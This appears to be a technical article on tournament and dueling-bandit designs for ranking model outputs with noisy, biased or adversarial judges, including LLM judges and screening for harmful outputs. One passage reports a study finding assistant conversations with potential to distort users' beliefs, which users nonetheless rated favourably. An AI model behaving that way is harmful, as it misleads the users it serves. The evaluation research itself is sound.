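Suppose three outputs have values 0, 1 and 2. The judge has to pick 2 over 0, but may pick 0 over 1 and 1 over 2. If it does, each output has one win and one loss, and the verdicts don't show which output is which. Any rule for choosing a winner could then pick the output with value 0, and choosing at random does so one time in three.

Larger pools make the problem worse. Acharya and colleagues consider an odd number of outputs, where one has a value of 2, half of the others have a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. The judge can answer so that every output wins exactly half of its matches. With 65 outputs, any design then returns an output with a value of 0 at least 49% of the time in the worst case.

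Finding the very best output can be harder still. If one output has value 1 and all the others have value 0, every pair is close, and the judge can again give every output the same number of wins. The developer can then only guess, and has a 1 in 65 chance of being right. More comparisons don't help, because the developer has already seen the verdict on every pair.

### Why a round-robin stays within two units

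A round-robin achieves the best possible guarantee. Let B be the best output and Y any output more than two units below it.

1. B beats Y, because they differ by more than one unit.
2. If Y beats another output Z, then Z is at most one unit better than Y. Otherwise the judge would have had to pick Z.
3. Z is therefore more than one unit below B, so B beats Z too.
4. B beats every output that Y beats, and also beats Y. B has more wins, so Y can't finish first.

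This proof applies to reactive judges as well as fixed ones. It also applies to any two outputs in the pool, so the full ranking never places an output above another that is more than two units better. The drawback is that ranking 64 outputs this way takes 2,016 comparisons.

### How chains and knockouts go wrong

In a chain, the current winner is compared with a new output each time. Suppose outputs of quality 3, 2, 1 and 0 arrive in that order. The judge can pick 2 over 3, then 1 over 2, then 0 over 1. The chain then returns the worst output, although the judge would have had to pick 3 over 0 in a direct comparison. With 64 outputs spaced one unit apart, the winner could be 63 units below the best.

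Shuffling the outputs doesn't solve the problem. Acharya and colleagues prove this for very large pools in which each level of quality has many more outputs than the level above. As a smaller example, suppose 64 outputs consist of one 3, three 2s, twelve 1s and forty-eight 0s, and the judge picks the worse output in every close pair. The chain always ends at a 0 if the last output to arrive is a 0, the last nonzero output is a 1, and the last of the 2s and 3s is a 2. Each condition has a three in four chance of holding, independently of the others, so the chain returns a 0 in at least 42% of random orders.

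In each round of a knockout, the best remaining output either advances or loses to one that is at most one unit worse. The best remaining value therefore falls by at most one unit per round. With 64 outputs there are six rounds, so the winner is at most six units worse than the best output.

With a bad draw, the value of the best remaining output can fall in every round. Suppose eight outputs have values 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the first round pairs 3 with 2, 1 with 0, and the other four 0s with each other. The judge picks 2 over 3 and correctly picks 1 over 0. In the semi-finals, 1 beats 2, and in the final, 0 beats 1. After three rounds, the winner is three units below the best output.

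Such a draw is unlikely to arise by chance. But Acharya and colleagues ran simulations suggesting that, in some large pools, a randomly drawn knockout still has a real chance of returning an output four units below the best. They left open how good a guarantee a plain knockout can give.

### Designs that limit the loss

Ajtai and colleagues' method, 2-MaxFind, uses several small round-robins. For 64 outputs it works as follows:

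1. Take any eight of the remaining outputs and play a round-robin among them.
2. Compare the winner with all the other remaining outputs, and drop every output that loses to it.
3. Repeat until at most eight outputs remain, then play a final round-robin.

If the best output reaches the final round-robin, the result is within two units of it. If it drops out earlier, it must have lost to an output at most one unit worse. That output also beats everything more than two units below the best, so only outputs within two units of the best remain. The method needs at most 2n^1.5 comparisons, which is 1,024 for 64 outputs, and a direct count at this size lowers the limit to 840. Because the method makes no random choices, a judge with fixed answers can do as much harm as a reactive one.

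Quick-select, from Acharya and colleagues, is simpler. It picks a random output as the "pivot", compares it with all the others and keeps only those that beat it. It repeats this with a new pivot from the remaining outputs until nothing beats the pivot, which is then the result. The best output is eliminated only if it is the pivot or loses to a pivot at most one unit worse. In either case, any output that beats the pivot is within two units of the best, so the result always is too.

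If the judge's answers are fixed in advance, quick-select needs fewer than 2n comparisons on average for n outputs. Every match has one winner and one loser, so a random pivot loses about half of its matches on average, and about half of the outputs remain. For 64 outputs, the average is at most 126 comparisons. A bound from Acharya and colleagues puts the chance of needing more than 384 at less than 4%.

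A reactive judge can remove this advantage. If all the outputs are equally good, the judge can say that each pivot loses to everything. Only the pivot then drops out each round, so quick-select makes all 2,016 comparisons. The result is still within two units, so the only harm is the money wasted on extra comparisons. To do this, the judge has to recognise the pivot, which is easy for a person who sees the same output in every pair. Dividing the comparisons among several people and mixing them with other work would make the pivot harder to recognise.

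A developer can also start with quick-select and switch to 2-MaxFind after 384 comparisons. The guarantee still holds because, at the switch, either the best output is still in the pool or every remaining output is within two units of it. Even with a reactive judge, the total is at most about 1,300 comparisons.

### Repairing the knockout

Acharya and colleagues' modified knockout saves a random sample of outputs before each round. When few enough outputs remain in the knockout, they join the saved ones in a final round-robin. If few outputs are within one unit of the best, the best is unlikely to meet one of them and lose. If many are that close, the random sample will probably include one. In either case, the final pool probably contains an output within one unit of the best, and the round-robin picks a winner at most two units worse than the best output in the pool. The winner is therefore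 within three units of the best overall with probability at least 1 − ε, even against a reactive judge.

The number saved before each round is

(1/ε) ln(1/ε) log₂ n

rounded up. With ε = 0.1, this is about 23 log₂ n, or 139 outputs for a pool of 64 and 162 for a pool of 128. The knockout stops as soon as the pool is no larger than this number, so in both cases it never starts and the method is just a round-robin. With 256 outputs, it plays one knockout round and then a round-robin among about 220 of them. That saves only about a quarter of the comparisons.

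A third method combines quick-select with the knockout to find an output within two units of the best against a reactive judge, again with probability at least 1 − ε. It first runs many quick-select steps. If the pool hasn't shrunk by at least a third, it repeatedly pairs the remaining outputs at random and keeps those that win more than three quarters of their matches. If the best output has few close rivals, it will usually pass this test. If it has many, one of them has probably already been a pivot, in which case everything left is within two units of the best.

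The number of comparisons grows in proportion to n, which resolved a question that Ajtai and colleagues left open. But the proven upper bound is 177 n log₂(1/ε) comparisons. With ε = 0.1, this is fewer than a round-robin needs only for pools of more than about 1,200 outputs, and below the 2-MaxFind limit only for pools of more than about 86,000.

| Design | Worst result against a reactive judge | Comparisons for 64 outputs |
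|---|---|---|
| Chain | 63 units below the best | 63 |
| Knockout | At most 6 units below | 63 |
| Quick-select | At most 2 units below | At most 126 on average if answers are fixed; up to 2,016 if reactive |
| 2-MaxFind | At most 2 units below | At most 840 |
| Modified knockout (ε = 0.1) | At most 2 units below, as a round-robin | 2,016 |
| Round-robin | At most 2 units below | 2,016 |

For a pool of this size, quick-select is the best choice if the judge's answers are fixed, and 2-MaxFind is safer if they may be reactive.

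A developer who needs a full ranking can use quick-sort. It also compares a random pivot with every other output, but then sorts the winners and losers separately in the same way. Acharya and colleagues prove that it never ranks an output above another that is more than two units better. If the judge's answers are fixed in advance, quick-sort needs no more comparisons on average than it would with a perfect judge and outputs of different quality, which is about 360 for 64 outputs.

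### Judging in batches

Quick-select can send out all the comparisons with one pivot at once, but it has to wait for the results before choosing the next. With a perfect judge and 64 outputs, it needs about four batches on average. Gopi, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection*, studied how far a design can reduce this waiting when the judge may be adversarial. With t batches and k items, they need on the order of

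t · k^(1 + 1/(2^t − 1))

comparisons. They also prove that no method can do much better. For 64 outputs, the power of k is 4,096 with one batch, 256 with two and 116 with three. The true numbers of comparisons also depend on constants, but most of the saving comes from allowing a second batch. A developer whose annotators take a day per batch may therefore prefer a two-batch design to quick-select.

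### How large is a unit?

The guarantee isn't useful if a model's 64 answers to a question all lie within two units of each other, because a random choice would also meet it. Long or technical answers are more likely to fall within this range, since readers can miss large differences in their quality. A developer could estimate the size of a unit by having people compare outputs with known flaws and seeing how serious a flaw must be before everyone notices it.

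Real judges also make occasional mistakes on clear pairs, which the model rules out. In quick-select with 64 outputs, the best one is compared with about 3.7 pivots on average before it wins or becomes the pivot. If the judge errs independently on 5% of comparisons, the best output loses to a pivot in about 17% of runs. In a round-robin, the best output can lose a few matches and still finish first.

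### A limited number of false answers on any pair

Dishonest voters also give false answers on pairs that aren't close. In research on dueling bandits with corrupted feedback, an adversary can therefore reverse up to C answers on any pair. The other answers follow fixed win probabilities, as in an ordinary dueling bandit problem.

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) shows how easily such an adversary can mislead four standard algorithms, including RUCB, RMED and Beat the Mean. If A beats B 60% of the time, an adversary that reverses a third of A's wins makes A seem to win only 40%. The algorithm soon ranks B above A and almost stops comparing the two, so it rarely gets evidence that would correct the mistake.

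By a rough calculation, RUCB with the setting that Mohankumar and Khapra used would compare A with B about 590 times in 100,000 rounds. The adversary would need to reverse about 120 answers. If the algorithm compared A with B in every round, the adversary would need to reverse about 10,000.

This weakness matters most in a service that runs for a long time, but if a developer paid for only 590 comparisons, the 120 reversals would be a fifth of the answers. Simply counting the wins in them would be no safer, since about 60 reversals would be enough to put B level.

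Agarwal and colleagues' own algorithm never drops a system permanently, and it chooses one side of each pair at random. It re-estimates the gaps between systems at each stage, so early corruption has less effect later. But the proof requires long stages. For ten systems and a 10% chance of failure, the first stage alone takes about 1.2 million comparisons. Shorter stages might work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

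### How guarantees worsen with corruption

The theorems measure harm by regret, the total amount by which the chosen systems fall short of the best. Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to C. Later work reduced the regret that each false answer adds.

| Algorithm | What the adversary knows before reversing an answer | Regret added by C false answers |
|---|---|---|
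| Agarwal and colleagues | The true results of all pairs, but not which pair the algorithm will choose | Order of K²C/Δ |
| Saha and Gaillard | The same | At most 2C |
| Di and colleagues | The chosen pair and its true result | Order of dC/κ |

Here K is the number of systems and Δ is the best system's smallest margin over a rival. With ten systems and a margin of 0.05, K²/Δ is 2,000, so the improvement to 2C is very large.

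*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) achieved it by having two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play against each other. Each copy picks one system for the pair at random, favouring those that have done well, and records a loss if its system is defeated. The method also has a guarantee when preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. Akash and colleagues extend this combination of guarantees to comparisons of several items at once.

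For ten systems and 100,000 comparisons, the tighter of Saha and Gaillard's two bounds on regret is about 4,000 plus C. If each of the nine weaker systems loses 60–40 to the best, comparing only weaker systems would give a regret of 10,000. The bound therefore rules out the worst outcomes but allows many poor choices even when every answer is honest.

Saha and Gaillard also ran simulations with ten options in which 20% or 40% of the answers were reversed. Their algorithm did better than RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling, though all of them got much worse. However, the answers were reversed at random, so the simulations test how the algorithms handle extra noise rather than an adversary who targets the best option. If 40% of answers are reversed at random, a 60% win rate falls to 52%, and the better option still wins more often.

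### When the adversary sees the pair

A dishonest voter sees the two outputs before voting, so the adversary in Di, He and Gu (2024), *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, is more realistic. Their algorithm describes each output by d numbers and learns a score from them, as a reward model does. Regret grows on the order of

(d√T + dC) / κ

over T comparisons, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general. κ is a lower limit on how steeply the win probability changes with the difference in scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that slope is p(1 − p), which is small for lopsided pairs. False answers on such pairs are therefore especially damaging, as with the two upsets that could change the leader in the Arena data.

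The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it has little other evidence about similar pairs, because a false answer does the most harm when few honest answers offset it. But honest answers about unusual outputs also get less weight, so the algorithm learns about those outputs more slowly.

To set the weights, the developer has to choose how many false answers to tolerate. If the judge gives more than that, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, T. A tolerance on the order of √T doesn't change the rate at which regret grows. For 100,000 comparisons, √T is about 316, or 0.3% of the answers. Di and colleagues cite a proof, for a related problem, that no algorithm that is nearly optimal without false answers can handle many more than on the order of √T of them.

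*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) finds a similar drawback in an older algorithm, which improves one option by small steps. The algorithm's setting α, which is at most 1/4, controls how well it tolerates corruption. Even with no corruption, its regret can grow at least as fast as T^(1 − α), which is T^0.75 at best, compared with √T for Di and colleagues' method. A developer who expects few false answers may therefore be better off spending money on checking the judges.

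### Preferences that change all the time

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) drop the limit on corrupted answers. Every win probability may change in every round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance. Because no system has to beat the others in every round, they measure regret against the system with the highest total Borda score. With K systems and T rounds, their algorithm's regret grows on the order of K^(1/3) T^(2/3), which they prove is nearly the best possible.

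Regret grows faster than √T because Borda scores also depend on results against weak systems. Two strong systems may differ only in how often they beat a poor one, so the algorithm must keep showing the poor one to find out which is better. For ten systems and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is about 37,000. If every weaker system's Borda score were 0.3 below the best, always choosing weak systems would give a regret of only 30,000, so the bound would guarantee nothing for that many comparisons.

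A simpler method works if one system's average Borda score stays ahead of the others' by a fixed margin from the first round. The method compares random pairs until one system is clearly ahead, then uses only that system. Random pairs keep providing evidence about every system, so a temporary change in preferences can't permanently hide a good one.

### How many false answers a tournament can withstand

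Tournament formats also differ in how many reversed judgments it takes to change the winner. Suppose a judge compares 64 outputs without error, but an adversary who sees each pair wants the 33rd-ranked output to win.

In a round-robin, the 33rd-best output has 31 wins, and the adversary has to reverse at least 31 answers to bring it level with the leader. In a knockout, six reversals are always enough, because the output plays only six matches. In quick-select, about six are enough on average. The adversary reverses the verdict whenever the output meets a better pivot, and if the output itself becomes the pivot, the adversary makes it beat every remaining output.

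Designs that need few comparisons are easier to manipulate because each answer has more influence. A developer can still use quick-select and then have different people compare the winner with 20 random outputs. If the winner is really the 33rd best, it will lose about ten of those comparisons, and the adversary would have to corrupt the new judges too to hide this.

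## Errors that repeat and preferences that run in circles

Most of the efficient designs, including RMED and Falahatgar and colleagues' knockout, repeat comparisons and treat each new answer as independent evidence. If a judge is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers is right 98% of the time. The extra answers add much less if judges tend to make the same mistakes.

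### What correlated votes are worth

The correlation ρ between two judges' errors measures how much more often they are wrong together than chance would predict. If each judge errs on 30% of pairs, two independent judges are both wrong on 9% of them. With ρ = 0.2, they are both wrong on about 13%. If every two judges have the same correlation, the average of m votes is as precise as the average of this many independent votes:

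m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 votes are worth 25/5.8, or about 4.3, independent votes. As the number of votes, m, grows, this value approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of votes is worth more than 5 independent ones.

The formula describes the precision of an average and doesn't directly predict how often a majority is right. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right on 80% of pairs, but only a 30% chance on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and the correlation between judges' errors is about 0.19. A majority of 25 judges is right on about 80% of pairs, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. More judges wouldn't help, because the majority already gets nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

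### How a knockout amplifies a preference for length

Suppose 16 answers are equally good, each is equally likely to be long or short, and a long answer beats a short one 70% of the time. The formula that Chen and colleagues used for correct answers also gives the chance that a surviving answer is long. That chance rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 78% and then 85% over four rounds. If every match is a best of five, the final chance is 97%, so repeating matches strengthens the bias.

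A round-robin has the same problem. With eight long and eight short answers, the long ones average 9.1 wins and the short ones 5.9.

Both people and language models seem to prefer longer answers. Length was associated with much of the preference that Yang and colleagues found among lawyers. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases. In 248 of them (59%), it picked a long answer where people had preferred a concise one.

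Such a preference isn't always a mistake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests checking whether people share it. Two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with and without headings, bullet points and bold text, and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o's preference was similar, but four other language models favoured formatting more than the annotators did. This check is rough because it relies on only 60 human verdicts.

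### How far judges share errors

Several research groups have recently measured these correlations, mostly for language models.

| Judges | Votes | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, language inference | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| The same nine, choosing the better answer | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| People, language inference | 10 | about 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 |
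| 32 language models, language inference | 32 | about 0.43 to 0.49 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each, choosing the better answer | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choosing the better answer | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first three rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). In language inference, the judge decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. On one dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

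The fourth row is from *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), which used the same collection of human labels. Its 32 models were worth no more than Kohli's nine.

People's errors appear less correlated than language models' errors, but the human estimate treats the majority label as correct, so it can't detect a bias that most people share, such as a preference for longer answers. Kohli also drew the ten votes from the pooled labels instead of following ten actual people.

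*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) also suggests that adding people provides more independent evidence than adding language models. A GPT-5 judge's ratings were closer to the group average than those of 29 of the 36 participants. But averaging over more people brought the ratings much closer to the population average, while averaging over more language models helped only modestly.

The last two rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The three strong models were right on about 92% of pairs, but made the same errors 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Their majority vote was still right on 93% of pairs, so the high correlation doesn't make them bad judges. The majority vote of five open-weight models was right on only 70.5%, although their votes were worth 2.8 independent ones, compared with 1.4 for the three strong models.

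Correlated votes can also make a small difference between two systems look significant. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs with ten votes on each. In up to 28% of the sets, the difference was significant in a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent but not in one that counted each pair once.

A low average correlation can be misleading too. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels so that a group of judges with a strong position bias was wrong on the same pairs. As they changed more labels, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the estimated worth of the ten votes from 3.4 independent votes to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions had become less accurate.

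### When each pair has one fixed answer

Repeating a comparison doesn't help when the judge makes the same error every time. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, worked out how much of a ranking a developer can still recover in that case. In their model, n items have a true order, and each pair has one fixed answer that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where γ > 0. Errors on different pairs are independent. This judge can be wrong even about very different items, unlike the judge that may answer adversarially on close pairs, but its errors are random.

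Their method looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability, no item is more than about log n places from its true position, up to a constant that depends on γ. The total displacement is on the order of n, so the average item is off by a constant number of places. The method needs answers on the order of n log n of the pairs.

This works because each item's position depends on comparisons with many different rivals. Suppose there are 100 outputs and each pair's fixed answer is wrong with probability 0.2. In a round-robin, the 10th-best output wins 73.8 matches on average and the 30th-best wins 61.8. Even counting wins puts these two in the right order about 98% of the time. The 10th and 11th differ by only 0.6 wins on average, which is too little to tell reliably which is better. If each repeat of a comparison gave a fresh answer, enough repeats would recover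 the exact order.

*Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) proves that no method can improve on these growth rates. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) achieves them with a much faster algorithm if fewer than a quarter of answers are wrong.

Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can allow some dependence between errors on different pairs, as long as each judgment is more likely right than wrong whatever the other judgments are. A strong preference for length breaks this condition. If a poor but long output has already beaten ten better short ones, it will probably beat the next one too. The method would then recover an order based partly on length.

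### How cycles arise

Random errors can produce a cycle, but so can the combined votes of people who are each consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. More votes from people with the same mix of tastes would only confirm the cycle.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people each rank the responses at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. When one response is plainly better, people's rankings agree far more than random ones would, so cycles should be most common among responses of similar quality.

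A single language model's preferences may also resemble those of a group whose members disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several consistent rankings combined explain a model's preferences better than one ranking does.

### Cycles in a language model's judgments

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two language-model judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with answers from many models. For each instruction, the judge compared every pair of answers from three models, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probabilities the judge gave to each answer and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

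They called results non-transitive if no consistent order fit them. This includes full cycles and cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. The table gives the share of instructions with non-transitive results.

| Judge and models compared | Counting near-even results as ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, models far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, models close together | 8.5% | 2.9% |
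| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models far apart | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, models close together | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Full cycles were therefore rare, and most of the inconsistency involved ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many ties because its preferences depended heavily on the order of the answers. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the answers swapped places, and averaging the two orders then gave a result near 50%.

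Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for length, determined the rest of the judge's comparisons and kept them consistent. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so an absence of cycles doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

They also argue that some of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences are genuinely circular, because a few non-transitive results remained where the order of the answers made no difference. But with closely matched models, this was true of only one of the 68 cases. Most of these cases seem to result from sensitivity to order or near-indifference between the answers.

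A second measure, which also covers milder inconsistencies, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each win rate from the other two and measures how far the actual rate is from the prediction. Across all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72%.

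### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline model and ranks them by win rate. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of models had the same rank in any two rankings.

Some of these changes have causes other than non-transitive preferences. Closely matched models can swap places by chance, and comparing strong models with a very weak baseline gives little information about which of them is better.

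The researchers proposed a full round-robin, with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all the results. They compared its ranking with a version of the Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for style. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the published correlations can be converted into the number of pairs in the wrong order.

| Method | Pairs out of order | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 35 | 17 |
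| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

Length control uses a statistical model to adjust each preference for the difference in length. It corrected 17 or 18 pairs, while the round-robin corrected four or five and needed ten times as many matchups. The comparison somewhat favours length control because the Arena ranking also adjusted for style. Still, removing a known bias seems to have mattered more than changing the format.

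### Cutting the cost with SWIM

Xu and colleagues also propose a cheaper format, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). Models enter the ranking one at a time:

1. The judge compares the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every instruction.
2. The program fits Bradley-Terry scores to all the results so far.
3. It matches the new model with the closest-scoring model that it hasn't yet met, then updates the scores.
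4. It repeats step 3 until the new model has met about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 matchups instead of 190. For 100 models, it takes 567 instead of 4,950, and adding another model takes seven more.

Without length control, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin did, and better than the single baseline did. The researchers didn't test SWIM with length control. SWIM also concentrates on close rivals, where GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of opponents can therefore affect the ranking, as it can on Chatbot Arena.

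### What each format returns when the top three form a cycle

Suppose eight outputs include A, B and C, which form a cycle and always beat the other five.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison with one baseline | If A is the baseline, C comes first. If B is, A does. If C is, B does. |
| Knockout | The one of the three that isn't in their first meeting |
| Three Swiss rounds | The same output as in the knockout finishes unbeaten |
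| Round-robin | A three-way tie with six wins each |
| RUCB or RMED | No settled answer, because there is no Condorcet winner |
| Copeland-based dueling bandit | Any of the three |

If A and B meet first in the knockout, A beats B and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B beats C and then loses to A. Whoever makes the draw can therefore choose the winner without changing any judgments, and the results wouldn't reveal the cycle. The round-robin's tie is more useful because it shows that the judgments don't identify a single best output.

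The margins may still rank the three. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time, A has the highest Borda score. A round-robin with enough comparisons would put A first, although most people prefer C to A.

### Which remedies help

Using different people for each comparison prevents one person's misunderstanding from deciding several matches. It doesn't remove a bias that most people share.

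Varying the language models in a panel has had mixed results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. But Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models.

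Choosing judges by their actual errors works better. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members of panels made up of the most accurate models. The replacements were less accurate individually, but their errors overlapped less with those of the other members. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Finding judges' errors requires items with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100.

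Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy helped much less. In Kohli's tests, standard methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a jury of three language models never beat the best single judge.

Showing each pair in both orders removes some order bias. It reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive results by 17% to 44% compared with a random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Showing both orders wasn't enough for the long therapy conversations in *PsychePass*, which split each conversation into stages and alternated which model came first. This made the bias negligible.

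Other errors remain after swapping. When Kohli reversed the order of the answer options, the nine votes were worth 2.15 independent ones instead of 2.18. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the value to 1.94. In Xu and colleagues' test with closely matched models, reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to order but raised the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153.

Length control improved Xu and colleagues' rankings the most, but it can penalise answers that are longer for good reason. A developer can measure the effect by reversing which answer is longer, as Yang and colleagues did.

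Spreading comparisons over many rivals helps when judges share errors on particular pairs. Suppose again that one output is better than fifteen equally good rivals, and that 20% of pairs are misleading. A knockout with seven votes per match takes 105 comparisons, and the best output wins with probability 0.41. More votes per match can't raise that probability much above 0.42, because the best output will probably lose any match where the pair is misleading. A round-robin with one vote per pair takes 120 comparisons, and the best output finishes first a little under half the time. If errors were independent, a knockout could do better than this round-robin with only 75 comparisons.

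The round-robin has this advantage only if the misleading pairs are scattered at random. If the best output is short and judges favour length, it will be at a disadvantage against every longer output, and comparing it with more outputs won't correct the result.

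## Finding the worst outputs

Any design that finds the best output can also find the worst one. The developer asks judges which of two outputs is worse and advances that one. A reversed knockout takes as many comparisons as an ordinary one, and errors affect it in the same way.

One good output is enough when choosing an answer to send to a user, but a developer looking for failures usually wants to find all of them. A reversed knockout, in which the worse output of each pair advances, returns only one of 100 outputs, even if five are dangerous. If the judge makes no errors, only the worst output can eliminate the second-worst, so the second-worst must be among the outputs that the worst one met. There are at most seven of these, so finding it takes at most six more comparisons, and the developer can find the third-worst in a similar way. If the judge errs, a dangerous output may be eliminated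 in the first round along with dozens of harmless ones.

Judges also need to be asked about harm, because the output people like least may not be the most harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic ratings to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Reversing ordinary preference votes to find the worst outputs would therefore tend to rank these conversations among the safest.

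### Comparisons give no absolute level

The worst of 100 harmless outputs is still harmless, but comparisons alone can't show this. Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score doesn't change the predicted win probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) follows the common convention of making the scores in a pool add up to zero. Borda scores always average one half. A pool of 100 polite answers and a pool of 100 dangerous ones can therefore have the same scores.

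Fixed reference items solve this problem. For example, experts could agree on an output that is just bad enough to count as a failure, and the developer could add it to every pool. Outputs that judges usually find worse than the reference would also count as failures. Several references, from mild to severe, provide a rough scale of severity.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to whole systems. Its automatic evaluator makes too many errors to measure the rate of unsafe responses accurately, so the benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference using the same evaluator. This cancels some of the errors that affect both.

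Another option is to combine comparisons with direct labels. The instructions in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) ask people to label harmless outputs 0 and to rank only the harmful ones among three answers to the same prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, use comparisons to reduce the number of labels. Their algorithm, Rank-Search, works as follows:

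1. Compare each output with random rivals and sort the outputs by win rate.
2. Ask people whether the middle output is harmful, repeating the question until the answer is clear. If it is harmful, move to the better half of the list, and otherwise to the worse half. For 100 outputs, about seven such checks locate the boundary.
3. Label every output that is clearly on one side of the boundary, and repeat the process with the rest.

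When few of the K outputs are close to the boundary, the number of labels Rank-Search needs grows in proportion to (log K)² instead of K. But it also needs roughly as many comparisons as a method without comparisons needs labels, so it saves money only if comparisons are much cheaper than labels.

Yes-or-no labels are probably better than comparisons for finding obvious failures, because a label requires reading one output instead of two. A developer looking for working weapons instructions should therefore have people label every output. Comparisons are more useful when harm is a matter of degree and people would draw the line in different places.

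### The pool may contain no failure

If each output has probability p of being a failure, independently of the others, a pool of n outputs contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 outputs is a failure, a pool of 100 has only a 9.5% chance of containing one, so even a perfect tournament would usually return a harmless output. The developer needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and about 30,000 if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

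Such rates are realistic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that the most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

A reversed knockout among 3,000 outputs takes 2,999 comparisons. If the outputs are long and each comparison takes seven minutes, that is about 350 hours of work to find what may be a single failure. Developers therefore usually screen every output automatically first and send only the suspicious ones to people.

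### An automatic screen sets the limit

Suppose a developer screens 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. The screen sends people 80% of the failures and 1% of the harmless outputs. People then see 1,079 outputs, of which about one in 13 is a failure, up from one in 1,000 before screening. A pool of 100 from this group will contain about seven failures, which is enough to make comparisons worthwhile.

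But judges never see the other 20 failures, so no tournament can find them. If the later design finds 90% of the remaining 80, the developer finds 72 of the original 100. Doubling the judging budget could raise this to 80 at most. The same problem arose when an automatic metric eliminated text-generation systems before people had seen their outputs.

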